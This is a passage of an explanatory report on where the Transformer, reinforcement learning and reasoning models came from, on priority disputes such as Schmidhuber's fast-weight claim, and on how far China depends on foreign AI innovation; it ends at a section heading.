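# Where the Transformer, reinforcement learning and reasoning models came from, and whether countries depend on those who invent such methods

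## What counts as inventing an AI method, and what it means to depend on one

Today's leading AI systems rest on a small number of ideas. Researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design behind most large language models, in 2017. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, then at the University of Massachusetts, began developing reinforcement learning, a way of training by reward, in the early 1980s. Since 2024, developers in the United States and China have used reinforcement learning to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Most countries use the results of this work but had no part in it. Policymakers, especially in China, now ask whether that should worry them and whether a country that wants original AI theory of its own can sustain it.

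*中国AI的当下与未来* ("The present and future of China's AI"), which the news site Huanqiu republished from the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily* in March 2026, says that researchers abroad still define most basic, disruptive architectures, while China typically makes incremental improvements to designs already in use. Chinese policy debate calls the first kind of work going "from 0 to 1". The essay was written by Yu Youcheng, a deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, Zhang Lihua, who helps run Fudan University's institute for intelligent robotics, and Wu Fei, dean of undergraduate studies at Zhejiang University. They also credit the company DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models with two original contributions to the architecture of language models, a form of attention that needs less memory and a better way of sharing work among a model's "experts".

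Three senior academics writing in a Party newspaper have little reason to understate Chinese achievements, so their concession deserves some weight. It doesn't deserve too much, because they go on to call for faster original work on basic algorithms and architectures, and acknowledging a gap helps that case. They also treat everywhere outside China as one place, "abroad", which hides differences among other countries. A commentary on Huanqiu the same month drew a similar contrast with the United States alone, describing it as strong in basic breakthroughs and individual innovation, and China as strong in coordination and large-scale application.

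### The ideas in question

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple calculating units, each of which passes numbers to the next layer. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The weights are learned during training rather than written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that an algorithm adjusts them whenever the network makes mistakes, and the network gradually picks up patterns from its examples. In a network for images, the first layers might learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces. A researcher can therefore invent an architecture (the plan of the layers and connections) or a training method (the procedure that sets the weights). Either is a foundational idea if many later systems build on it.

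A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then turns the model into something useful, such as an assistant that answers questions. If the developer publishes the finished model's parameters, they are called open weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model.

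The Transformer is an architecture that Google built for translation and that most leading general-purpose models now use. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, so they took many steps to connect two distant words. The Transformer can connect them in a single step through self-attention, an operation that weighs every word by its relevance to every other. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's announcement for general readers, gives the example of linking "bank" to "river" in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river." The design also suits chips that do many calculations at once, which sped up training by as much as ten times.

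Reinforcement learning is a training method much older than the Transformer. The trainer lets a system act and then gives it a reward, a signal of how good the behaviour was, instead of showing it the correct answer. A program learning the board game Go might receive a reward only for winning and have to work out which moves led to the win. ACM (2025), the computing society that gave Barto and Sutton its Turing Award for this work, lists the Go program AlphaGo and the chatbot ChatGPT among the method's later uses.

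A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without this training answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line, while the reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before choosing the bean. For mathematics and code, developers can train with a verifiable reward, which is an automatic check of whether the final answer is right or the program passes its tests. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, the company's first reasoning model, solved an average of 74% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o.

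The Transformer is the only architecture in this list. Yu, Zhang and Wu's sentence about who defines "basic architectures" therefore does not cover who invents training methods, which account for much of the recent progress.

### Three meanings of "first"

People who argue about who invented a method often mean different events by "invention". Some mean the first statement of the idea, in a paper or a working sketch. Others mean the first demonstration that it works on a problem of practical size, or the point when the rest of the field adopted a particular version.

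The convolutional network, an architecture for recognising images, was first built in Japan, first put to practical use in the United States and first widely adopted after work in Canada. Kunihiko Fukushima built a many-layered network that learned to recognise visual patterns at the laboratories of the broadcaster NHK in Tokyo in 1979, according to History of Information's *The Neocognitron, Perhaps the Earliest Multilayered Artificial Neural Network*. Between 1988 and 1998, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey developed networks of this family that read handwritten digits well enough for cash machines to process cheques with them. General adoption began only in 2012, with AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. The university's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved* reports that very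 few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. The university is describing its own work, but Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) also dates today's prevailing approach to AI from AlexNet. A Swiss group had presented DanNet, a similar network that also did well on images, some months before AlexNet.

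Each of these events shows something different about a country. Stating an idea first is evidence that the country can produce original theory. Making the idea succeed at scale also takes engineers, money and a problem worth solving. Wide adoption shows whose version others build on, and it can come more than thirty years after the idea.

The distinction also explains the two halves of the Huanqiu essay. The essay praises DeepSeek for its "experts", which are part of a design called mixture of experts. A network of this kind contains many sub-networks, and a router picks which of them handle each token. Robert Jacobs and colleagues stated the idea in 1991. In their version every expert usually ran on every input, so a network with twice the experts needed about twice as much computation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer (one of the Transformer's eight authors)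 and colleagues, removed that limit. It describes networks with up to thousands of experts, of which only a handful run for any one example. Running only a few experts creates a balancing problem, because the router may send too much work to some and leave the others almost untrained. Yu, Zhang and Wu credit Chinese work on this problem.

DeepSeek's engineers also split the large experts into many small ones, so that the router could combine finer pieces of knowledge with the same amount of computation. They kept a few shared experts active for every token to supply commonly needed knowledge. DeepSeek-V2 had 236 billion parameters but used only 21 billion for each token.

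Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, offers a usable test for telling an invention from an optimisation. A change counts as a milestone if it introduces a design choice that engineers can adjust independently, moves the system's main bottleneck somewhere else, and is inherited by later architectures. By this standard Li finds eight milestones since 1991, including DeepSeek's small and shared experts. Li places two later models on the same line of more and smaller experts, Kimi K2 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 384 experts, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with 128. This is one person's ordering, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI took anything from DeepSeek, but it does make "mostly optimises" look too blunt here. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) also names Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Qwen's,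 among those that greatly increased the design's popularity. Someone who reserves "invention" for the first statement of an idea will still date this one to 1991.

Chinese developers have also begun to go after older parts of the standard design. In April 2026 Huanqiu reported on a presentation by Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, of replacements for three of them:

- the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, where the team's MuonClip is twice as efficient in computation as the usual choice;
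- full attention in every layer, where a hybrid called Kimi Linear generates text five to six times faster on very long inputs;
- residual connections, the shortcuts that carry information past each layer, where the new version lets a layer choose which earlier results to draw on.

Even MuonClip is partly an adaptation, because it extends an existing optimiser, Muon. These replacements will become foundational ideas from Beijing if other developers build on them for years, and will otherwise remain improvements to one company's models.

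### Four forms of dependence

Innovation dependence, in the sense that matters for policy, is a country's reliance on ideas, people or research tools from abroad that it could not quickly replace. Using a foreign idea therefore does not by itself make a country dependent on it. Whether a country could quickly find a replacement can differ for each thing it imports.

Published ideas are the easiest to replace, because nobody can take them back. Google released the Transformer's code along with the paper, and Uszkoreit told readers they could train their own network with a few commands. A country that builds everything on the Transformer can no more lose access to it than to calculus. But it might depend on future foreign papers. Citations show how much its researchers draw on foreign work, but dependence would become visible only if foreign publication stopped and domestic progress then slowed.

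Companies also keep some know-how to themselves. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it withheld the model's raw reasoning from users and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that the company had published little about how the training worked. In such cases, it helps to look at the imitation lag, the time between a method's first appearance and its reproduction elsewhere. Here the lag was about four months, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) set out a stage-by-stage training recipe for a reasoning model the following January. When the lag is short, imitators may have worked the method out alone, hired people who knew it, or trained on the leader's outputs, and only the first of these looks like independence.

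Researchers' careers can show a country's dependence on people. Yu, Zhang and Wu write that China's top AI talent used to rely heavily on returnees with overseas backgrounds. They say this is changing, but concede that China still has fewer researchers in the top 0.1% than other countries. Checking for this dependence means tracing where the people behind important work studied and where they were employed when they did it, then seeing what happens when visas, salaries or politics disrupt researchers' movement. Most careers are hard to assign to one country. Sutton took a doctorate in Massachusetts, worked for AT&T in New Jersey, moved to the University of Alberta in Canada, and spent six years with the London company DeepMind. In Toronto's case, the ideas remained published, while Google bought the company that AlexNet's three creators had started.

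Research tools include chips, the software that runs on them, and other people's models. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on one computer with two Nvidia cards, which almost any university could afford. Training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of chips or more. Yu, Zhang and Wu acknowledge that Nvidia's hardware and its CUDA software dominate high-end training, and that individual Chinese chips still lag behind. The evidence for this kind of dependence is which hardware developers actually use for training and what happens to their work when an exporter stops selling it.

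Models become research tools through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation is cheap and spreads abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are secret. But it requires a teacher, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, it cannot directly produce a model better than the best existing one. If a laboratory falls behind after losing access to a foreign teacher, it was dependent on that teacher, even if its benchmark scores had suggested otherwise. Other countries can also depend on Chinese models in this way. Citing a joint study by MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Yu, Zhang and Wu put Chinese open models at 17.1% of worldwide downloads in 2025, ahead of American ones at 15.8%.

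A country may be strong in one of these areas and weak in another. Yu, Zhang and Wu write that China now trains most of the engineers it needs but still lacks chips that match Nvidia's best.

### What the evidence can settle

Original papers show who published an idea first and where they worked, but not how soon someone else would have found it. Counts of publications, models and researchers measure where activity is concentrated today, but they are a poor guide to foundational work. Yu, Zhang and Wu find that China has led the world in AI papers for about five years, but they also say that the basic architectures come from elsewhere. Studies of how ideas spread can show whether a method spreads further because it started at a prestigious place, but they can't easily show whether the neglected alternatives were any good.

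Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a country does well by relying on research done elsewhere, but it can't establish whether AI meets them. The papers cited in patents link particular inventions to foreign science, but patents miss whatever firms give away or keep secret. Cases in which one country's researchers suddenly lost access to another's work come closest to an experiment, because they show what those researchers could not replace. Such cases are few, and most differ from AI in important ways. National research programmes show what governments got after funding original research, but not what the same researchers would have done without the money.

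## The origins of the Transformer in the published record

Before 2017, the usual network for translating text was a recurrent neural network, which reads one word at a time and carries a running summary from each word to the next. Each summary depends on the one before it, so a computer cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. During training, corrections also pass back through the sentence one word at a time. Training time therefore grows with the length of the text, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Adding processors does little to shorten it, so recurrent networks were poorly suited to graphics chips.

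Recurrent networks also lost information over long stretches of text. A translation system of 2014 had an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. The encoder turned every sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, tried such a system on an English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker". The first half of the French translation was correct, but the rest strayed from the meaning of the original and ended with a phrase about someone's state of health.

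Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had eased the problem in 1997 with long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent unit with gates that control what enters and leaves its memory. But an LSTM still has to hold all the text it has processed in one state. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, warned that this could fail when the text is long or the memory is small.

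### How attention works

Bahdanau and colleagues kept a separate list of numbers for every source word. For each word of the translation, the decoder took a new weighted average of those lists, a method called attention. A small network, trained together with the rest of the system, set the weights. On the phrase "European Economic Area", the trained system put most weight on "Area" first and then worked backwards, which gave the French order, "zone économique européenne".

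BLEU scores a machine's translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it overlaps with human ones. In 2014, adding attention to a recurrent network raised its score from 17.8 to 26.8 for systems trained on sentences of up to fifty words. Longer training brought the score to 28.5, still below the 33.3 achieved by Moses, the established phrase-based system.

The Transformer applies the same idea within a single text. It multiplies each word's numbers by three sets of learned weights to make a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key to find out which words are relevant, and then mixes the values in proportion. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote this as:

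Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, so a chip can process the whole sentence in a few large multiplications. Each key has d entries. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

For example, suppose the query is (1, 0) and three words have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so d is 2. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

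| Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √2 | *e* to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 |

If the three values are 10, 0 and 20, the output is 0.40 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.40 × 20, or about 12. The second word gets a fifth of the weight even though its key does not match the query at all. Training can make the weights more uneven by producing larger numbers. With a query of (10, 0), for example, the second word's weight falls below 0.001.

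The division by √d matters when keys are long. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of 64 numbers. If the entries are random with a variance of 1, dot products typically differ from zero by about 8, and a dot product that is larger by 8 gives one word roughly 3,000 times the weight of another. They suspected that such extreme weights leave training with almost no signal to learn from. Dividing by √64, or 8, reduces the ratio to less than 3.

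Each layer runs this operation in eight parallel "heads", each with its own learned weights. Uszkoreit showed how one head handled two sentences in which "it" refers first to an animal and then to a street. The head's attention weight shifted to the correct noun in each case. This matters for translation into French, where the two nouns differ in gender and "it" must be translated differently.

Attention by itself ignores word order. The designers therefore add a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each word's numbers to mark its position. They also accept heavy computation for long texts, because the network compares every pair of words. A text of 1,000 words requires a million comparisons per head, and one of 100,000 words requires ten billion.

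### Results and training cost

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, the smaller version for 12 hours and the larger for three and a half days. The larger model scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The best earlier result, 26.4, came from an ensemble of several trained models. The larger model also beat the mixture-of-experts network that Shazeer had helped design earlier the same year, a single model that scored 26.0.

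"Attention Is All You Need" estimates the computation used in training by multiplying training time, number of chips and speed per chip, which gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations for the larger Transformer. For translation into German, this matched Google's previous single model, while ensembles of models took three to eight times as much. The smaller Transformer also beat every earlier German score, using about a third of the computation of the rival that needed the least. For French, the larger model scored 41.8, and competing single models had taken at least four times the computation. The smaller model scored lower in French than every rival listed in the paper.

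The published French scores differ slightly. The text of the paper that reports 41.8 also gives 41.0, and its abstract in the conference proceedings gives 41.1 for French and 27.5 for German. The team was still collecting French results minutes before the submission deadline. The Transformer was the best single model by any of these scores, but only 41.8 beats the best French ensemble, which scored 41.3.

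A well-funded university laboratory could have afforded eight chips, so computing power alone doesn't explain why the Transformer came from Google. But the final runs were only part of the work. The published comparison includes 18 variations on the smaller model, and one team member, Niki Parmar, built and tested many more.

### Where the parts came from

A Transformer layer consists of attention followed by a small ordinary neural network that processes each word separately. Most of the other parts around these two operations came from papers that other groups published in the three years before the Transformer.

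A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a change to that input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used these connections to train networks of up to 152 layers, and won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.57%. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, designed it partly for recurrent networks, where the previous method was hard to apply. The Transformer was trained with the Adam optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each weight based on that weight's recent gradients. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced it in *Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization*.

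The 2014 attention system was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language, which held it back. On sentences with no unknown words, it scored 36.2 to Moses's 35.6. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, solved the vocabulary problem by splitting rare words into frequent fragments, so that a system can handle words that did not appear in its training data. For English-German translation, the Transformer used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 such fragments.

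Two papers from 2016 applied attention within a single text. Cheng and colleagues added it to an LSTM so that the network could use all the earlier words of a sentence as well as its latest state, though it still processed one word at a time. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues removed recurrence in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, their model matched the 86.3% accuracy of Cheng's network with about a ninth of the parameters. Adding attention within each sentence, an idea they credited to Cheng, raised the accuracy to 86.8%.

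| Component | Published by | Where the authors worked |
|---|---|---|
| Learned attention | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | Jacobs University Bremen; Université de Montréal |
| Adam optimiser | Kingma and Ba, 2014 | University of Amsterdam (later OpenAI); University of Toronto |
| Subword units | Sennrich and colleagues, 2015 | University of Edinburgh |
| Residual connections | He and colleagues, 2015 | Microsoft Research, Beijing |
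| Attention within a sequence | Cheng and colleagues, 2016 | University of Edinburgh |
| Attention without recurrence | Parikh and colleagues, 2016 | Google, New York and Mountain View |
| Layer normalisation | Ba and colleagues, 2016 | University of Toronto (Hinton also at Google) |

Only one of these seven papers came entirely from the United States. The inherited parts also affected the Transformer's results. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, came from a Toronto group that included all three creators of AlexNet. Without it, the smaller Transformer lost 1.2 BLEU points in tests, more than the 0.9 it lost with one attention head instead of eight. The American team relied throughout on foreign ideas that were all already public.

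Residual connections are hard to credit to a single country. Four Chinese researchers wrote the residual paper in Beijing for an American company. Bela, in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*, reports an analysis by the journal *Nature* that ranks it as the most-cited scientific paper of this century. The paper is good evidence that people in China could produce a foundational idea in 2015, but weaker evidence about Chinese institutions.

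### What the 2017 combination added

Parikh and colleagues had already shown that attention could work without recurrence, but their basic model ignored word order. It wrongly classified "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as following from a sentence in which horses pull a carriage that holds a dog. Ignoring word order was tolerable for comparing two sentences, but not for translation, which has to get the order right.

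Vaswani and colleagues described the Transformer as the first model to turn one sequence into another with self-attention alone. They added position signals, the scaled dot product and multiple attention heads, and used six layers in both the encoder and the decoder. During training, they hid later words from the decoder so that each prediction could use only what came before. This masking is why the design transfers so easily to language models, which also predict each word from the preceding text.

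Much of the Transformer's novelty came from removing components. At a panel that NVIDIA hosted in March 2024, Llion Jones, one of the eight authors, recalled that the team had begun removing pieces of the model to see how much worse it would get, and were surprised that it improved. Other groups knew the components but lacked evidence that the recurrent core was unnecessary, and few people expected it to be. Jakob Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical.

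### The eight authors

Uszkoreit worked on language at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and began thinking around 2014 that attention might replace recurrence. His co-authors on the 2016 paper were pleased with the result and left to use it in Google's products. He then suggested the idea over lunch to Illia Polosukhin, who needed a way to answer search questions within milliseconds. Ashish Vaswani joined from the building next door, followed by Parmar and Jones. Łukasz Kaiser and his intern Aidan Gomez merged their project with the group's.

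Early versions of the Transformer performed about as well as LSTM systems. Then Noam Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, overheard the group talking as he walked down a corridor. He wrote his own version of the code, and the results improved sharply.

These are the participants' recollections from years later, when the paper was famous, and they have probably embellished the chance meetings somewhat. But a footnote in the paper supports the outline of their account. It credits Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks, Vaswani and Polosukhin with building the first models, and Shazeer with scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention. It also says the names are listed in random order.

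| Author | Origin | Studied at | After the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashish Vaswani | India; raised mostly in the Middle East | University of Southern California | Adept, then Essential AI |
| Noam Shazeer | United States | Duke University | Character.AI; back to Google in 2024 |
| Niki Parmar | India | University of Southern California | Adept, then Essential AI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Born in California to German parents; raised in Germany | Germany | Inceptive |
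| Llion Jones | Wales | University of Birmingham | Sakana AI, Tokyo |
| Aidan Gomez | Canada | University of Toronto | Cohere, Toronto |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Poland | Wrocław and Aachen | OpenAI |
| Illia Polosukhin | Ukraine | Kharkiv | Near |

Six of the Transformer's eight inventors were born outside the United States, and most of the eight were at least partly educated abroad. Of those six, only Gomez founded a company in the country where he grew up. People born or educated in India, Poland, Ukraine and Britain helped invent the Transformer, but they did so in a place where they worked close enough to overhear one another.

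Google didn't keep the advantage for long. OpenAI moved faster with the published design. Soon after the paper appeared, OpenAI's chief researcher, Ilya Sutskever, suggested that a colleague, Alec Radford, work on it, and the first GPT models followed. Google put Transformers into its translation service and a language model called BERT in 2018, but ChatGPT came from OpenAI. By early 2024, all eight of the paper's authors had left Google.

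### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

Schmidhuber, who co-invented LSTM, dates the first kind of Transformer to March 1991. He repeated the claim in June 2026 in an essay with a preface by David Ha of Sakana AI, which Jones helped found. He bases the claim on a technical report about fast-weight networks that he wrote at the Technical University of Munich. An ordinary network's weights stay fixed after training, but in his design a "slow" network learns to rewrite the weights of a second, "fast" network as each new input arrives, so the fast weights act as a short-term memory.

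In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) set out the mathematical link. Without the softmax in the attention formula, the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. The order of multiplication then no longer matters, so the network can multiply each value by its key first and add the products to a running total, W. It can then discard the individual keys and values, because the answer to any query is W times that query.

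In the earlier example, multiplying the values 10, 0 and 20 by their keys gives (10, 0), (0, 0) and (20, 20), which add up to W = (30, 20). The dot product of W with the query (1, 0) is 30. Multiplying the values by the three dot products, 1, 0 and 1, and adding the results also gives 10 + 0 + 20 = 30. A fast-weight network of 1991 updates its memory by adding such products of values and keys to a running total.

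Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in this result, but the algebra is correct and anyone can check it. The equivalence is with *linear* Transformers, a later family that replaces the softmax with a simpler function, and even there it holds only "apart from normalisation". It does not cover the 2017 design, which uses the softmax and so has to store every key and value.

That difference matters because a running total has a fixed size, so stored items eventually interfere with each other. In the example, the word with key (0, 1) had a value of 0, but querying W with (0, 1) returns 20 because the third word's key overlaps with it. Schlag and colleagues show that interference becomes unavoidable once there are more items than entries in a key. Irie and Gershman, in *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers*, classify fast-weight networks as recurrent networks with a two-dimensional memory.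 By that description, the 1991 design is related both to linear attention and to the recurrent networks the 2017 team was trying to move away from.

The reply to Schmidhuber is that an equivalence noticed thirty years later is different from an architecture people can use. *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter essay written with AI help, makes this case in detail. It argues that the 2017 team found a particular combination of attention, normalisation, position signals and training recipe, in a form that suited the hardware and worked on real text. It also grants that computing was vastly more expensive in 1991, so the lack of a large demonstration then is weak evidence against the idea.

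There is little sign in the paper that the Google team drew on the Munich work. Vaswani and colleagues cite two papers that Schmidhuber co-wrote, but neither is on fast weights. The connection between fast weights and attention was already in print. Schlag and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others. The Google team most likely reached attention through Bahdanau's translation work, without needing the work on fast weights. The Munich work has a good claim to be the first statement of linear attention, but none to be the first demonstration of a Transformer at practical size.

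In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) raises a similar dispute about residual connections, and his case there is stronger. Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, which Schmidhuber supervised, proposed connections with a fixed weight of 1 to keep the training signal from fading. In May 2015, seven months before the Microsoft paper, Schmidhuber and two colleagues published Highway Networks, very deep networks with gated connections past each layer. With the gates fully open, a Highway Network becomes a residual network. Researchers adopted the simpler version from Microsoft's Beijing team.

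Schmidhuber's group worked out much of the Transformer's mathematics early. The companies that grew rich from it were based elsewhere, and Schmidhuber now works in Switzerland and Saudi Arabia.

### Changes since 2017

At the 2024 panel, Gomez said that the world needed something better than the Transformer. Since then, researchers have mostly replaced individual parts of it, and much of that work has come from outside Google.

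Transformer models dropped the sine and cosine waves early. In 2021 Su Jianlin and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen proposed rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees per word. A query at word 7 rotates by 70 degrees and a key at word 4 by 40, and position affects their dot product only through the 30-degree difference. Words 107 and 104 give the same difference, so the network can learn "three words back" once and apply it anywhere. Real models rotate many pairs of numbers at different speeds.

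Researchers in Edinburgh and Zurich developed a form of normalisation that needs less computation. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's numbers and divides by their spread. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) dropped the subtraction. Its acknowledgements list a European Union grant, a British-funded computing cluster at Cambridge and, for Biao Zhang, a scholarship from the Chinese company Baidu. Meta used both rotary encoding and this normalisation in its Llama models from 2023, and many later developers adopted the same combination. Rotary encoding is therefore a clear case of American developers building on an idea from a small Chinese company.

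Designers also replaced the ordinary network in many layers with a mixture of experts, a design that Google scaled up in 2017 and DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, later refined. DeepSeek's other main contribution was a way to reduce the memory that attention uses. A model that writes text has to store the keys and values of every earlier word. In each decoder layer, the smaller Transformer of 2017 stored eight keys and eight values per word, each 64 numbers long, for a total of 1,024 numbers. Modern models store far more. In 2019 Shazeer proposed that all heads share one key and one value, which saves memory but can reduce quality. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced with DeepSeek-V2 in 2024, stores one short compressed list of numbers per word and uses learned weights to recover every head's keys and values from it. Moonshot used the same method in Kimi K2.

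The changes to the Transformer published in 2025 and 2026 seem to come largely from Chinese laboratories, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the architecture of their leading models, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba release weights that anyone can inspect. Chinese laboratories may be ahead in architecture, or they may be rediscovering things that American companies keep to themselves, and the published papers don't show which.

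Most of this recent work tries to reduce the computation needed to compare every pair of words. DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2025, uses sparse attention, in which a lightweight scoring step picks a limited number of earlier tokens and the model computes full attention only for those. The scoring step still covers every pair, but with much less arithmetic for each. Around the start of 2026, DeepSeek also published a version of the residual connection with several parallel streams between layers, extending an idea from the Chinese company ByteDance. Moonshot published its replacement for the residual connection a few months later.

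Researchers still disagree about how far developers can push such savings. Gwern Branwen's running bibliography, *‘self-attention’ directory*, lists a 2025 paper called "Attention Is Not What You Need" and a 2026 one called "Debunking Claims about Sub-Quadratic Attention". *Deep Learning for Physicists*, from November 2026, still presents the quadratic growth of computation with input length as a drawback of the design.

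Linear attention has meanwhile returned, along with some of Schmidhuber's line of work. Schlag and colleagues had proposed a fix for the overfull memory in their 2021 paper. Before storing a new value under a key, the network looks up the existing value and adds only the difference. If a memory holds 10 under some key and the new value is 20, plain addition gives 30, while the corrected rule gives 20. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia made this "delta rule" train quickly on modern chips and added a way to erase old content. In 2025 Alibaba used their version in Qwen3-Next, and Moonshot extended it for Kimi Linear. Both companies kept ordinary softmax attention in about one in four layers because a fixed-size memory still loses information.

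## The origins of reinforcement learning in the published record

Reinforcement learning developed over most of the twentieth century, much more slowly than the Transformer. Its parts came from animal psychology, military planning and game-playing programs, and researchers in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union often learned of each other's results late.

### The basic terms

The game of noughts and crosses can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A state is the situation the learner faces, such as a position on the board, and an action is something it can do there, such as placing a cross in a corner. The reward is a number the learner receives after each action, such as 1 for a winning move and 0 for any other. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from that point on if it follows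 its policy, which in this game equals its chance of winning.

An early move in a game may earn a reward of 0 but lead to a position with a value of 0.9. A learner with accurate values can play well by picking the move that leads to the best next position, so most methods focus on estimating values. This is hard because a reward may come many moves after the action that earned it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research in the United States, called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961.

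Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recalls being surprised at how many earlier researchers thought they were studying trial and error when their systems were correcting themselves against known answers. In 1954, for example, Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated a network that learned from reward, but their next paper was entirely about classifying patterns.

### Psychology, planning and games

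The American psychologist Edward Thorndike set out the principle of trial-and-error learning in 1911. An animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn in a similar way, though he did little to develop the idea. The machine would make random choices and record them tentatively, then keep the records after a "pleasure" signal and cancel them after a "pain" signal.

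The mathematics of value came from RAND, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. Richard Bellman, a Stanford mathematician who spent the summer of 1949 there, took up problems that require a series of decisions. His method, dynamic programming, rests on a relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max [r + γV(s′)]

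Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the available actions. If chance affects the outcome, the formula uses averages. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while another gives no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 2. With γ at 0.9, the second action is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it is the better choice. Bellman's method starts from the final states and works backwards.

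In *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Dreyfus reprints Bellman's explanation of the name "dynamic programming" from his memoir. Bellman wrote that he chose it in 1950 to hide mathematical research from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". Wilson didn't take office until 1953, so the story can't be right as told. The memoir also describes how Bellman came to see the solution to a decision problem as a policy, a rule that tells the decision-maker what to do in any situation.

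Dynamic programming has two drawbacks. It requires a complete description of how actions change the state, so Bellman's method solved the decision problem without any learning. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the problem, so ten quantities with ten possible levels each give ten billion states.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer who joined IBM in 1949, worked in his spare time on a program that learned to play checkers. The program scored a position with a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces. It also looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards on the assumption that each side would choose its best move. It then adjusted the weights to bring the current position's score closer to the one found by looking ahead. The program could practise alone by playing both sides of a game. Samuel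 reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

In Britain, Donald Michie built a learning machine out of matchboxes. Each box stood for a position in noughts and crosses and held beads in a different colour for each possible move. Michie drew a bead at random to choose the move, then added or removed beads after the game according to the result. By 1968 he and Roger Chambers in Edinburgh had a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had reached the end of its track. Barto and Sutton later used the same task in their experiments.

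### Learning automata in Moscow

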